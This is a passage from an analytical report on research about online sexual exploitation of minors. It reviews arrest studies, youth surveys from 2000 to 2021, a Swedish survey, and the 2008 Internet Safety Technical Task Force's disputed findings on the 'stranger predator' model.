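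The ratios are much weaker evidence about crimes that police never heard of, which are probably the majority. Online cases may have been easier to catch because special units were looking for them and the messages often survived as evidence, but they may also have been harder to detect because nobody saw the two people together and many departments had no training. A small share in 2000 also doesn't rule out rapid growth. The 7% figure could reasonably have seemed alarming for a route that had hardly existed six or seven years earlier.

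Nationally, cases of sexual abuse confirmed by child-protection agencies fell by 51% between 1990 and 2005, while internet use was spreading. This decline counts against claims of a great wave of new crime, but it is compatible with a smaller rise in online cases. A few hundred arrests would barely change a national total, and most crime indicators record forcible offenses better than nonforcible ones like these.

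### The counts for 2006 and 2009

The researchers repeated the study for arrests made in 2006, when MySpace was at the center of the alarm. The University of New Hampshire's *Related Studies*, an overview of the project, reports that all arrests for technology-related sex crimes against minors rose from 2,577 to 7,010, and that arrests of online predators more than tripled. An official could have quoted the second increase in good faith and still misled an audience, because nearly all of it came from arrests of people who had approached undercover officers. Those arrests rose from 644 to 3,100, while arrests for crimes against actual children whom the offender had met online rose from 508 to 615, or 21%. The share of teenagers using the internet rose slightly faster over the same years, from 73% to 93%.

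The undercover arrests had some value, since one in eight of the people caught in the first round had also committed crimes against a real child. But, as with *Dateline*'s stings, the number caught depends heavily on how many decoys are in chatrooms.

The 2013 summary by Wolak and colleagues compares the internet-initiated cases in the two years. A few of its figures for 2000 differ by a point or two from those in the 2008 article.

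| Share of arrests for internet-initiated crimes | 2000–01 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim aged 13 to 17 | 97% | 93% |
| Offender posed as a minor | 5% | 20% |
| Offender hid his sexual intentions | 21% | 15% |
| They met in person | 76% | 73% |
| Violence | 4% | 5% |
| Abduction | 3% | 2% |
| First met in a chatroom | 80% | 40% |
| First met on a social network site | 0% | 33% |

According to the summary, the nature of these crimes changed little despite the arrival of social networks. That is right for violence, abduction and meetings, but it is hard to say the same of the second row, offenders who posed as minors. Their share rose fourfold, and their arrests rose from about 25 to more than 120, so the stranger-predator model was closer to the truth in 2006 than in 2000. One possible reason is that offenders were getting younger. *National study finds large increase in arrests of online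 predators*, the University of New Hampshire's press release for the second round, reports a significant increase in arrests of offenders aged 18 to 25, and a man of 20 can pass for 17 more easily than a man of 45. Even so, four out of five offenders in 2006 did not pose as minors.

The press release also reports no evidence that offenders were stalking or abducting children based on what the children had posted on social network sites. Only 4% of those arrested for crimes against actual young people were registered sex offenders, so a rule keeping registered offenders off MySpace would have missed nearly all of those arrested.

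Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2012), in *Trends in Law Enforcement Responses to Technology-facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes*, found that arrests for crimes with identified victims doubled between 2006 and 2009, and that the increase was in cases where the offender knew the victim in person. Such offenders could be coaches, relatives or family friends, who also had phones and computers.

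Wolak and Finkelhor (2013), in *Are crimes by online predators different from crimes by sex offenders*, use data from the third round to compare 143 men who had met their victims online with 139 who already knew theirs. All had used online messages for sexual communication with a minor. Those who had met victims online were less likely to have a criminal background and more likely to have used online messages to deceive. In both groups, a minority of cases involved deception, and most of the crimes were statutory rape or offenses without physical contact, such as asking a minor for sex. Wolak and Finkelhor conclude that neither group should be treated as more dangerous, and that children should learn that any sexual overture from an adult is a crime, whoever the adult is. This conclusion applies to known offenders who used online messages, since the comparison did not include those who never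 did.

### Crimes that never reached an arrest

All three rounds depend on arrests and on what police officers remembered or had written down. Using arrests was sensible because an arrest made it more likely that a crime had happened, and police knew more about those cases. But some kinds of offender are much easier to catch than others.

Arrest records probably overstate how often online offenders used violence, because parents report a missing child at once, while a girl who believes she is in love may tell nobody for years. Correcting for this bias would probably weaken the case for the stranger-predator model. The records may also understate deception, because a man who hides behind a false name, collects pictures and never arranges a meeting is hard to identify. The share of offenders who lied could be considerably higher among those who were never caught.

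The questionnaire also had a gap. It asked agencies about cases in which the offender and victim "first met on the Internet" or the offender committed a sexual offense online. A man who read a girl's profile, never wrote to her and waited outside her school would not clearly fit either description. Prosecutors warned about this crime in 2007, but the study was not well designed to find it. The best evidence against their warning is that by October 2007 the researchers had completed more than 400 police interviews for the second round without finding a single case.

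Surveys of victims, unlike arrest records, do not depend on police. Jeglic and Winters (2023), in *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, surveyed 332 American adults who had experienced unwanted sexual contact as minors in 2001 or later. Only 8.5% had first met the offender online, although about half had exchanged messages or calls with him at some point. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, so they do not represent all victims. Those with more than one abuser answered about the one they had the most contact with, which would tend to leave out strangers. Despite these limitations, the result agrees with the arrest records, and it comes from researchers outside the New Hampshire group.

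In the Turkish forensic study by Aslan and colleagues, only 6% of cases began with online contact, and 81.3% of the children in those cases described the offender as a friend or boyfriend. Penetrative abuse was more common in the online-initiated cases, but Aslan and colleagues caution against concluding that meeting online leads to worse abuse. Teachers reported a third of the face-to-face cases and may have noticed abuse at an earlier stage, whereas online relationships may have come to light only after they had become physical. The two groups also differed in age and sex. Of the 432 cases of penetrative abuse, 382 began with face-to-face contact.

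The Turkish records support the American picture of victims who trusted the offender, but they do not confirm that the offender was usually an adult. Aslan and colleagues could not separate teenage offenders from older ones, so some of the "boyfriends" may have been 16. The American arrests of 2000 included no victims under 12, but about a fifth of the children in the Turkish online cases were that young.

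## What surveys count, and how definitions change the answer

Arrest records miss unreported crimes, and young people report very little. In the first national survey of young internet users, they told nobody about 49% of the unwanted sexual approaches they received online, and only about one in ten were reported to a teacher, an internet company or the police. Researchers can find these incidents by asking young people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. One result of that survey, "one in five," became a standard argument for the stranger-predator model, although the researchers had measured something else.

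### What the first survey asked

Ernest Allen, NCMEC's president, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1998 that he knew of no meaningful research on the risks children faced online. Congress then ordered a survey. Between August 1999 and February 2000, interviewers for the Youth Internet Safety Survey spoke by telephone to 1,501 people aged 10 to 17 who had used the internet at least once a month for the past six months. They interviewed a parent first and needed the parent's permission to talk to the child. *Sex Differences in Youth-Reported Depressive Symptomatology and Unwanted Internet Sexual Solicitation* (Ybarra, Leaf and Diener-West, 2004) reports that 82% of the eligible households they reached took part.

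*Online Victimization* (Finkelhor, Mitchell and Wolak, 2000) reported that 19% of the young people surveyed had been sexually solicited online in the past year. It counted a young person as solicited if anyone on the internet had, against their wishes, tried to get them to talk about sex, asked them for intimate sexual information or asked them to do something sexual. It also counted sexual approaches by adults that the young person had welcomed. Very different events counted equally toward the 19%. Someone asked a 13-year-old girl her bra size. Someone invited a 17-year-old boy to "cyber" (describe sexual acts to each other in a chatroom), and he said no. An older man kept bothering a 15-year-old girl, asked whether she was a virgin and wanted to meet her.

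The young people believed 48% of the solicitors were under 18 and 24% were adults, and they did not know the age of the other 27%. They thought only 4% were over 25. Finkelhor and colleagues wrote that a lot of the behavior "looks and sounds like the hallways of our high schools." They also warned planners against picturing the threat too narrowly, a mistake they said had hampered work against child molestation a generation earlier.

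The survey data supported the "stranger" half of the stranger-predator model better than the "predator" half. In 97% of episodes the young person had met the solicitor online, so young people recognized hardly any solicitors as classmates or relatives. Meeting online also meant that nobody could check the solicitors' ages, so some of the 48% reported as minors may have been adults posing as teenagers.

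Even so, the survey's figures limit how many of the solicitors could have been adults. It recorded details of 293 episodes, and the 24% attributed to adults come to about 70, or just under 5% of the 1,501 young people. Adding every solicitor of unknown age gives about 150, or 10%. Adults could have approached one in five only if every apparent teenager was also an adult in disguise.

The approaches that parents feared most were much rarer. About 3% of the young people had received an aggressive solicitation, which involved an attempt at offline contact. Adults made 34% of these, about 15 episodes, or 1% of the sample. None of the young people reported sexual contact with an adult they had met online. The closest case was a 16-year-old girl who met a man in his thirties in a public place and refused to spend the night with him.

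Finding no cases among 1,501 people does not show that there were none in the country. By a common rule of thumb, if a survey of *n* people finds no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, which here is 1 in 500. Nearly 24 million young people were regular users, so as many as 48,000 could have had such contact in a year without the survey detecting any. Finkelhor and colleagues wrote that sexual relationships with adults certainly occurred but were probably too infrequent for a survey of this size to detect. Allen, in his message at the front of their report, gave a rough count of 785 cases in 1999 in which an adult or a child had traveled to meet someone first encountered online. Some of those were probably duplicates, and police never heard about others. A telephone survey works well for unwanted messages, which are common, but it provides little information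 about these rare meetings, for which the arrest study is better evidence.

### How "one in five" came to mean predators

NCMEC announced the results on June 8, 2000. The next day a US government news service ran Porter's *Twenty Percent of Children on Internet Report Sexual Advance* (2000), which used "children" in its headline for regular users aged 10 to 17. CBS News said that more than 15,000 young people had taken part, ten times the real number, and that their stories showed how a mouse-click could let in a "cyber-sex predator." Hansen's version on *Dateline* in 2004 also included a predator.

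In 2006 the claim appeared in the Deleting Online Predators Act, a bill in Congress to make schools and libraries that received federal subsidies keep minors away from commercial social networking sites and chatrooms. The first sentence of the bill's findings, printed in the Congressional Record (2006), describes sexual predators who approach minors and then states that one in five children "has been approached sexually on the Internet." The bill credits this figure to the attorney general and does not mention the survey.

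*Spreading "1 in 5" Number Does More Harm Than Good*, a 2008 Slashdot article, collected other versions of the statistic. An ABC News subheading and a congressman's press release said online predators had approached one in five children. A safety website sponsored by a Virginia county said pedophiles had approached 20% of children who used chatrooms.

Each retelling changed only a few words. "Anyone" became "a predator," a question about bra size became an "approach," and the age range was left out. An editor could defend any one of these changes as shortening a headline, but together they turned a finding about unwanted messages, roughly half of them apparently from other teenagers, into a finding about adult criminals.

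The researchers' vocabulary made this easier. Slashdot's article pointed out that NCMEC never said that predators had approached one in five children, only that one in five were "sexually solicited online," and argued that people would almost certainly think the phrase referred to predators. That seems right, because although Finkelhor and colleagues had defined "solicitation" carefully, in ordinary English a person who solicits a child is a criminal. In the foreword to their report, Senator Judd Gregg also wrote about online predators and about children being "most vulnerable to Internet deceptions." Someone who read only the foreword would have come away with the stranger-predator model, though the figures a few pages later suggested a different one.

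### From 19% to 9%

The researchers repeated the survey in 2005 and 2010, asking the same questions of about 1,500 young people each time. Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2012) compared all three rounds in *Trends in Youth Internet Victimization*.

| Share of young internet users, past year | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted sexual solicitation | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Aggressive solicitation | 3% | 4% | 3% |
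| Online harassment | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| Unwanted exposure to pornography | 25% | 34% | 23% |

Solicitation fell by half in the decade when teenagers joined MySpace and Facebook and public alarm peaked. It fell furthest among the youngest, from 10% to 2% of those aged 10 to 12, and least among 16- and 17-year-olds, from 23% to 14%. Jones and colleagues suggest that teenagers' move from chatrooms to sites where they mostly talked to people they knew may have contributed, and that safety lessons and publicity about prosecutions may have made young people and solicitors more careful. If the lessons helped, the campaigns deserve some credit, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

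The fall is only partly reassuring. Aggressive solicitation, the kind closest to what parents feared, did not change significantly. Among eligible households that interviewers reached, the refusal rate also rose from 18% in 2000 to 46% in 2005, so some of the first drop, from 19% to 13%, could reflect a change in who agreed to talk. The second drop, from 13% to 9%, is harder to explain this way because the refusal rate was still 46% in 2010.

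The figures are also a poor measure of predation by adults. Jones and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that adult predators solicit one in ten young people, or that predation has declined. The main survey questions asked about sexual talk that the young person did not want, but victims in the arrest cases had often welcomed the offender's attention. To include such cases, the researchers added anyone who described an online sexual relationship with an adult. They found none in 2000, eight in 2005 and one in 2010, too few to show a trend. The solicitation rate overstates predation because it includes solicitations by other teenagers, but it can also miss victims, such as a girl who thinks the man is her boyfriend.

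Harassment was the only one of the four measures to rise in both rounds. *Online Harassment in Context* (Jones and colleagues) attributes the increase mainly to people posting or sending comments about a young person for others to see. Among girls, harassment rose from 10% in 2005 to 15% in 2010. In the 2000 survey, 63% of harassers were under 18, and victims knew 28% of harassers in person, compared with 3% of solicitors. The stranger-predator model left out this harm by peers.

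The 2005 results appeared while Congress was considering the Deleting Online Predators Act. That week, the Internet News column *Parents Smarter Than Congress?* noted that almost 80% of solicitations had happened on home computers and fewer than 10% on computers in schools or libraries, the only places the bill covered. The foreword to the second survey's report, *Online Victimization of Youth*, repeated the 2000 foreword's statement that "we have not done enough." Harassment and unwanted pornography had increased since then, so the statement was defensible, but the writers could use it whether solicitation was rising or falling.

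### The survey of 2021

In late 2021, Finkelhor and colleagues asked 2,639 adults aged 18 to 28 eleven yes-or-no questions about sexual experiences in childhood that involved the internet or a phone. The oldest respondents were about 13 when the alarm centered on MySpace. The researchers combined the answers into overlapping categories.

The later survey kept the old definition of online solicitation, which was unwanted sexual talk, questions or requests from anyone. It found that 22.5% of respondents had experienced this before they were 18. The 2000 survey found 19%, but that figure covered a single year, so saying that one in five young people were "still" being solicited would compare one year with a whole childhood.

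The broad category of online child sexual abuse came to 15.6%. It included cases where someone took or shared a sexual image of the child without permission, pressured the child into providing one, or threatened to share one. It also included paid sexual activity, and intimate conversation or picture-sharing with someone at least five years older, even if the young person wanted it. Unwanted solicitation counted only when the solicitor was a known or suspected adult. Finkelhor and colleagues based this on offline research, which does not normally count a classmate's unwelcome sexual question as sexual abuse.

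The 5.4% figure for grooming by an adult covered the episodes of sexual pressure, willing sexual contact and paid activity in which the other person was a known or presumed adult. The definition did not require the slow building of trust that the word usually suggests, so a single unwanted sexual question from an adult would count.

Contact with someone at least five years older was the most common component of the 15.6%, at 8.6%, and the total depends heavily on which of these cases are counted. A 13-year-old exchanging pictures with a man of 30 clearly belongs in it, but opinions will differ about a 17-year-old with a partner of 22. In *The prevalence of child sexual abuse with online sexual abuse added*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2024) found that 13.5% of their sample had experienced conventional abuse. Adding the online categories raised the total to 21.7%, or to 19.7% when willing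 contact with an older partner was counted only for those under 16. They caution that many of these episodes involved other young people as offenders and do not fit the stereotype of an adult who molests a child.

The survey has two serious weaknesses. Some respondents were describing events from more than ten years earlier, and they may have forgotten mild ones or misremembered who was responsible. Participation was also very low. The polling company Ipsos had recruited a standing panel by sending letters to randomly chosen addresses. It invited 13,884 panel members in the right age range, and about 20% completed the survey. Most people who got the original letters had never joined the panel, and the cumulative response rate, which includes them, was 1%. The researchers adjusted the results to match the population in age, sex, education, income and region. They could not adjust for unknowns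 such as whether people who had suffered abuse were more willing to answer questions about it. They describe such low response rates as typical of modern surveys and cite evidence that the panel performs as well as older methods. That is a reasonable defense, but the percentages are still rough estimates.

### The same thousand people

The effect of the definitions is easiest to see with a group of 1,000 people who match the survey's results.

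| Out of 1,000 people | Total | Known offline | Known only online | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicited by anyone | 225 | 53 | 4 | 168 |
| Sexually abused online | 156 | 97 | 17 | 53 |
| Groomed by an adult | 54 | 43 | 10 | 3 |

The three rows overlap because most people groomed by an adult also count as abused. Some rows add up to more than their totals because some people described more than one episode.

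Three editors could write these headlines from the table:

- More than one in five young people solicited for sex online, three-quarters of them by someone unidentified
- Six in ten victims of online sexual abuse knew the offender in person
- One young person in a hundred groomed by an adult known only online

All three are accurate. The one about solicitation would suit a campaign against online strangers, and the one about victims who knew the offender would suit a critic of that campaign. The last comes closest to describing the danger in the stranger-predator model, and people could read it either way, because one in a hundred is a small share of online abuse but also means ten students in a high school of 1,000.

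The disagreement is mostly about the 168 people in the "unidentified" column. Finkelhor and colleagues left the solicitations these people received out of the abuse figure because many were brief and nobody knew who had sent them. Suppose that half of the 168 had heard from adult strangers, and that none of them were already among the 156. Counting them would raise the number of people abused online to 240, and the 97 who knew their offender offline would make up only 40% of that total. Whether most offenders are people the victim knows therefore depends partly on whether a crude message from an unknown adult counts as sexual abuse.

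Even the 168 is uncertain, because it combines people who did not know who had solicited them with people for whom the survey had no answer. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2023), in *Which dynamics make online child sexual abuse and cyberstalking more emotionally impactful*, used the same survey and reported that the offender was unknown in only 23% of episodes of unwanted sexual contact. In 66%, it was a partner, friend, relative or other acquaintance. The most likely explanation is that the later paper left out episodes without an answer, since it gives the offender's relationship to the victim for 1,643 of its 2,056 episodes. Interviewees answered detailed questions about no more than two episodes each, and the researchers prioritized the rarer kinds, so many of the missing answers probably concern ordinary solicitations. The same survey can therefore support either "three in four did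 not know who it was" or "two in three knew the person," depending on how the analyst treats missing answers.

### How common and how bad

Counting episodes gives a rude question the same weight as a threat to publish a nude picture, but the young people in the 2000 survey reported different levels of distress. In three-quarters of solicitations they were upset or afraid only a little or not at all, while in one-fifth they were very or extremely upset. Ybarra and colleagues also found that, among those solicited, young people with symptoms of major depression were more than twice as likely to be distressed as those with few or no symptoms. It is unclear whether depression made the messages harder to bear or the messages had added to the depression.

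The 2023 paper by Finkelhor and colleagues tries to measure severity directly. For each of 2,056 episodes of online sexual abuse or stalking, people rated how angry, afraid, sad, embarrassed, anxious, distrustful, alone and ashamed they had felt at the time. The researchers combined the eight ratings into a score on which zero is roughly average.

| Kind of episode | Share of episodes | Emotional impact |
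|---|---|---|
| Threat to share a sexual image | 6% | 0.84 |
| Image taken without permission | 3% | 0.83 |
| Image shared without permission | 8% | 0.71 |
| Repeated unwanted contact (stalking) | 20% | −0.25 |
| Unwanted sexual talk, questions or requests | 33% | −0.46 |

Solicitation was the most common kind of episode but among the least upsetting. The most upsetting kinds, which involved the misuse of images, were fairly rare. Ranking dangers by distress rather than number would therefore put image misuse first and direct attention toward intimate partners, who were the largest group of offenders in all three kinds of image misuse, at 43% to 46%.

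Finkelhor and colleagues also compared types of offender. Episodes with offenders the victim had met online had the highest average score, 0.19, compared with 0.09 for intimate partners and −0.32 for offenders the victim could not identify. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for what happened in each episode, the victim's history and other factors. Adults were no worse than other offenders either. The researchers concluded that peers and known offenders do as much harm as adults and strangers and should get more attention in prevention.

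The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The adjusted comparison used only 747 of the 2,056 episodes, and only 93 episodes in the whole set involved someone known or suspected to be over 25, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The comparison group of "not adult" offenders also seems to include people of unknown age. For threats to share an image, that group is 72% of offenders, which equals the 2022 paper's combined figures for offenders under 18 (31.4%) and of unknown age (40.6%). The claim that peers were the majority of offenders is therefore doubtful. Including people of unknown age probably does not make peers look more harmful than they were, though, because episodes with unidentified offenders were milder than average and would lower the group's score.

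A score for remembered feelings also does not measure the worst outcomes, such as injury or lasting illness, and no survey can interview a child an offender has killed. Finkelhor and colleagues say their results do not extend to victims seen by police or therapists. The study does show that image abuse by a classmate or boyfriend can be very distressing, so it would be wrong to treat it as minor just because the offender was not a stranger.

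### Most online abusers unknown in Sweden

A Swedish survey appears to contradict the American one, in which 62% of those who had experienced online abuse named someone they knew offline. Löfström-Bredell, Åkerman and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual violence across gender identities and sexual orientations*, analyzed answers collected from 9,430 people aged 16 to 29 between October 2023 and January 2024. Statistics Sweden drew the sample at random from the national population register, and 23.7% of those invited responded. Among respondents, 13.2% of the women and 2.8% of the men had experienced online sexual abuse. Of these, 56.5% of the women and 66.1% of the men named someone unknown as the abuser.

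Differences in categories explain at least part of the gap. The American category of online abuse includes the sharing of sexual content without consent, which the Swedish researchers asked about in a separate question. Swedish women most often said an acquaintance had shared their images (44.4%), ahead of someone unknown (36.7%), so moving these cases into the main category would bring the Swedish figures closer to the American ones. Finkelhor and colleagues also left out solicitors nobody could identify, who are the most likely to appear as "unknown" in a survey that counts them.

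The Swedish respondents could choose more than one kind of abuser. Among the women, 33.3% named an acquaintance, 28.3% a current or former partner, and smaller shares a relative or someone else close to them, which adds up to about 66%. If few women named more than one of these, a majority could have been abused online by someone they knew, even though a majority had also been abused by someone they did not know. For the men, the known categories add up to far less, so it is clearer that unknown abusers predominate, although this is based on only 112 men.

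The age range matters as well. The American survey counted only events before age 18. The Swedish one asked about a person's whole life, so a 28-year-old woman could be describing something that happened when she was 25. Adults may meet more unknown people online than teenagers do, and we cannot tell from the Swedish results whether the pattern for children alone would be the same. The label "unknown" is also unclear. The American survey separated people the victim knew only online from people the victim could not identify. The Swedish researchers list only "someone unknown" and "an acquaintance," and a man whom a girl had chatted with for six weeks might fall under either.

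None of this rules out a real difference. The Swedish survey took place two years after the American one, whose respondents often described events from the early 2010s. Reports of extortion by strangers have risen sharply since then, so online abuse by unknown people may have become more common in both countries. Testing that would require asking the same questions in both places, recording the year of each episode, and counting people under 18 separately.

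## The 2008 task force and why officials rejected its findings

By the end of 2007, the arrest study and two national surveys had contradicted much of the stranger-predator model, but the officials who relied on it had taken little notice. In 2008 the state attorneys general asked for help finding ways to check the ages and identities of people on social networks. A group led from Harvard University took on the work and began by investigating what was happening to children online, but several attorneys general rejected its findings.

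### The agreement with MySpace

On January 14, 2008, after nearly two years of talks, MySpace signed an agreement with the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and every state except Texas. The text, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Safety* (2008), lists dozens of changes MySpace had made or planned. For example, the profiles of users under 16 would be private, and adults could not add those users as friends without knowing their last name or email address. Most of the changes dealt with contact from adults, underage users or unsuitable content. Cyberbullying appeared as one option in a menu for reporting images.

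MySpace also promised to organize a task force "with a focus on finding and developing online identity authentication tools," which confirm a user's identity and age. Roy Cooper of North Carolina and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut had led the attorneys general in the talks, and Cooper's press release called age and identity verification vital to protecting children from online predators. The attorneys general had therefore chosen a safeguard before anyone had established which dangers it needed to prevent.

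Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society ran the task force. John Palfrey, a Harvard professor, chaired it. Its board of researchers was led by danah boyd, who had complained in 2006 of a "culture of fear." The 29 member organizations included MySpace, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, NCMEC and several child-safety groups. Three members (Aristotle, IDology and Sentinel) sold age or identity checks. No police force or attorney general's office was a member.

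### Risks first, then tools

The members decided that they could not judge a safety tool without knowing which dangers children faced. Anne Collier, a task force member, wrote in *Law enforcement & social media now working together* (2013) that the attorneys general had been "prescribing a solution before there was a diagnosis." After boyd's board reviewed the American research, including the New Hampshire studies, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force summarized the results in *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008).

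The task force concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by peers, were the most frequent threats to minors, online and offline. Young people reported sexual solicitation by other minors more often than by adults. Predation by adults remained a concern, but police cases typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting a man for sex. Harassment was common on social network sites because teenagers mainly used them with people they already knew. Solicitation was more common elsewhere. A young person's mental health and family life predicted risk better than their choice of website.

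The claim about bullying is about how often it happens. An attorney general could accept it and still put predators first because rape is worse than an insult, and the task force's summary contains little that rebuts this argument.

A second board of technology experts reviewed 40 products that companies had submitted, including age checks, filters and software that analyzes text. The board said it was cautiously optimistic, but almost all the products raised privacy or security problems. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology or set of technologies.

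Age checks did badly because they rely on public records, and few exist for minors, as the task force explained in passages that Technology Liberation Front reprinted. A website can confirm that someone is an adult by comparing the details he types in with those records, but it cannot confirm that someone is a child. This is enough for selling wine, because the buyer wants to prove his age, but it does not keep adults out of a space for teenagers, because an adult who wants to get in will not enter his own details.

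Verifying that a user is a child would require a parent or school to vouch for her. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Statements from Members of the Task Force* (2008) contains several objections to this. The child-safety coalition iKeepSafe wrote that nobody had a reliable way to establish who a child's custodial parent was, and asked what would happen when someone hacked the database. Adam Thierer, then at a free-market think tank, asked what would stop a predator with children from using his own child's credentials. Collier and Larry Magid of ConnectSafely worried about teenagers whose parents would refuse permission, including gay teenagers and those with abusive parents. Checks on adults would also not stop one 15-year-old from harassing another.

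John Morris of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another member, gave a further reason in the news story *Study blasted for downplaying online threats to children*. Few 40-year-old men were tricking 15-year-olds into sex, he said, so age checks would do little about the actual problem. He was only partly right. A site can restrict men who give their true age without verifying it, as MySpace did with its rule on adding friends, so age checks matter only for men who lie. But such rules also give men a new reason to lie. Few offenders posed as teenagers in the chatrooms of 2000, where adults lost nothing by being honest, and that is weak evidence of what they would do on a site that shut adults out.

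### "Outdated or inadequate"

The task force published its report in January 2009. Blumenthal responded the same day in a press release, the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *CT Attorney General Calls Social Networking Report "Step Forward"* (2009). He called the report a step forward but said it downplayed predators by relying on research that was "outdated or inadequate." Education Week's *Internet Fears Seen as Overblown* (2009), an Associated Press story, misquotes this as "outdated and inadequate."

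He was right that much of the research was old. The task force wrote that many of the studies of police cases predated social networks, and the first arrest study ended two years before MySpace opened. Members who supported the report, including iKeepSafe and the volunteer group WiredSafety, raised the same concern. boyd answered at a Berkman Center talk that the review ran up to the fall of 2008, and that she had telephoned the researchers, who checked their latest data and found the same patterns. Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Internet Safety Technical Task Force* records her answer in live notes, which their writer warns contain mistakes. Blumenthal could not check the researchers' latest data because they were unpublished.

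The New Hampshire figures for arrests in 2006 later supported each side on different points. More offenders were meeting their victims on social network sites and posing as minors, a change the older studies could not have shown, but violence and abduction were still rare.

One recent study did cover social networks. Collier (2009), in *Pennsylvania case study*, quotes Michele Ybarra and Kimberly Mitchell's finding that 15% of young people had received an unwanted sexual solicitation online, but only 4% had received one on a social network site. Aristotle complained that the report left out leading researchers' own warning about how little research existed on the subject.

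Blumenthal also objected that "blaming the victim is appalling and outrageous." This was unfair to the task force, which had called predation an abhorrent crime. But it had also said that minors "contribute to some of the problems" as they get older, and Parry Aftab of WiredSafety told the Associated Press that children were typically at risk because they put themselves at risk. A parent could easily hear blame in those statements. The finding that a girl knew the man was an adult is useful for designing a warning for her, but it has no bearing on his guilt.

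### Fifty thousand sex offenders on MySpace

Aristotle, a task force member, made the most serious complaint in its statement. MySpace had found more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders among its users in the past year, and Aristotle wrote that the task force had not even requested the data on them. Blumenthal cited the same figure and added that for every offender found there might be "countless" others using false names and ages.

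A few weeks later, MySpace responded to a subpoena from Blumenthal and Cooper by disclosing that it had removed about 90,000 sex offenders from its site. Cooper said the news cast doubt on parts of the task force's report, according to Government Technology. In CRN's *MySpace Removes 90,000 Sex Offenders From Site*, Blumenthal calls the figure "compelling proof" that social networking sites were still "rife with sexual predators."

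The figure proves that tens of thousands of people with convictions for sex crimes had joined a site that millions of teenagers used. MySpace had good reason to remove them, and doing so did not harm the teenagers. But having an account is not an offense, and sex-offender registries also list people whose victims were adults. To estimate offenses from the number of accounts, someone would have to find out how many of the 90,000 had written to minors, what they wrote, and whether they did so more often than other adults. The size of the number is not conclusive either, because Aristotle put MySpace's membership at more than 100 million, which means the offenders were fewer than one user in a thousand.

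The 2006 arrests had shown that most of the men parents feared were not on any registry. Some of Blumenthal's "countless" others probably existed, but no evidence could disprove his claim about how many there were.

Aristotle was still right that someone should have studied the records. Information on what 50,000 known offenders did on MySpace would have been the best evidence on how such people use social networks. The task force itself recommended research on registered offenders, but it could not compel anyone to provide the data. *MySpace gives sex-offender data* (Collier, 2007) reported that when eight attorneys general publicly demanded offender information in May 2007, MySpace replied that federal privacy law required a subpoena or similar legal order. Attorneys general, unlike professors, can issue subpoenas. Collier argued in 2009 that they could then make the information public,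 so they were better placed than the task force to fill the gap they complained about.

Aristotle also accused MySpace of destroying the offenders' records. The January 2008 agreement contradicts this by listing the preservation of the data for law enforcement among MySpace's safety measures, but it does not prove that MySpace preserved the data.

### Arrests in South Carolina and Pennsylvania

Henry McMaster, the attorney general of South Carolina, went further than Blumenthal. He withdrew his state from the attorneys general's working group, to which the task force reported, and wrote that the findings were "as disturbing as they are wrong." As evidence, *McMaster Rips Faulty Internet Predator Report* (South Carolina Attorney General's Office, 2009) cites 147 arrests that 43 law enforcement agencies had made since 2004 by placing undercover officers online. Sixty-six of the cases had ended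 in convictions, and the rest were pending.

That is about 30 arrests a year. McMaster's figures have the same limitation as *Dateline*'s, because they count men who approached decoys. The police were right to pursue men who tried to entice a child, and the task force did not suggest otherwise.

According to Palfrey, some attorneys general also said that they received sexual messages immediately after putting up a profile of a 14-year-old girl. boyd replied that anyone who posed as a 12-year-old, posted nude photographs and asked for sex would get such messages, but real children were not doing that. Her example was much more extreme than the decoy Palfrey had described. Records from Pennsylvania are a better answer to the attorneys general's claim.

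Tom Corbett, Pennsylvania's attorney general, called the report "incredibly misleading" and said that his office had arrested 183 predators in four years, all of whom had used the internet to contact minors for sex. Nancy Willard, the teachers' adviser who had criticized the safety lessons of 2007, read the press releases on those arrests. Technology Liberation Front's *Nancy Willard Puts Social Networking Risks in Context* (2009) reports her finding that in 166 of the arrests, the man had contacted an undercover agent. Only eight incidents involved actual teenagers, and police learned of four of them from the computer files of one man they had caught in a sting. The releases mentioned offenders lying about their age only 12 times. Corbett's office had kept at least one decoy teenager's profile on MySpace since November 2006, and Willard found no sting that had started there.

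Willard concluded that chatrooms were far less safe than social network sites, but her evidence is mixed. Agents carried out 144 of the stings in chatrooms, but they would make their arrests there if that was where they spent their time. The MySpace decoys are more informative, although it is unclear how much effort the unit put into them. In five of the chatroom stings, the man had looked at the decoy's MySpace profile or suggested that she look at his, so some offenders were using the site to learn more about a girl they had met elsewhere.

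She also compared the arrests with the 9,934 child victims of sexual abuse whom Pennsylvania's rape crisis centers and sexual assault programs helped in one year. The comparison is loose, since Corbett's unit was one of many agencies that could investigate such crimes. But even if the unit found only one in a hundred of the cases in which someone used the internet to form a relationship with a teenager, its eight incidents in four years would imply about 200 cases a year, equal to about 2% of the number of children the centers helped.

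The review covers one unit in one state and depends on what its press office chose to mention, but it is good evidence that the 183 arrests did not involve 183 children. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Corbett announces arrest of five Internet predators* (July 2009) gave a new total of 226 arrests. The five latest men had propositioned agents they allegedly believed were 13- and 14-year-old girls.

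### The question of independence

Some critics distrusted the task force because of who had convened it. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said that MySpace had been able to "rent out" the Berkman Center as a private think tank. Kathryn Montgomery, a professor at American University, said the report was what the industry wanted, though she also thought people had exaggerated the risks to children. Palfrey said he had received no money for the work.

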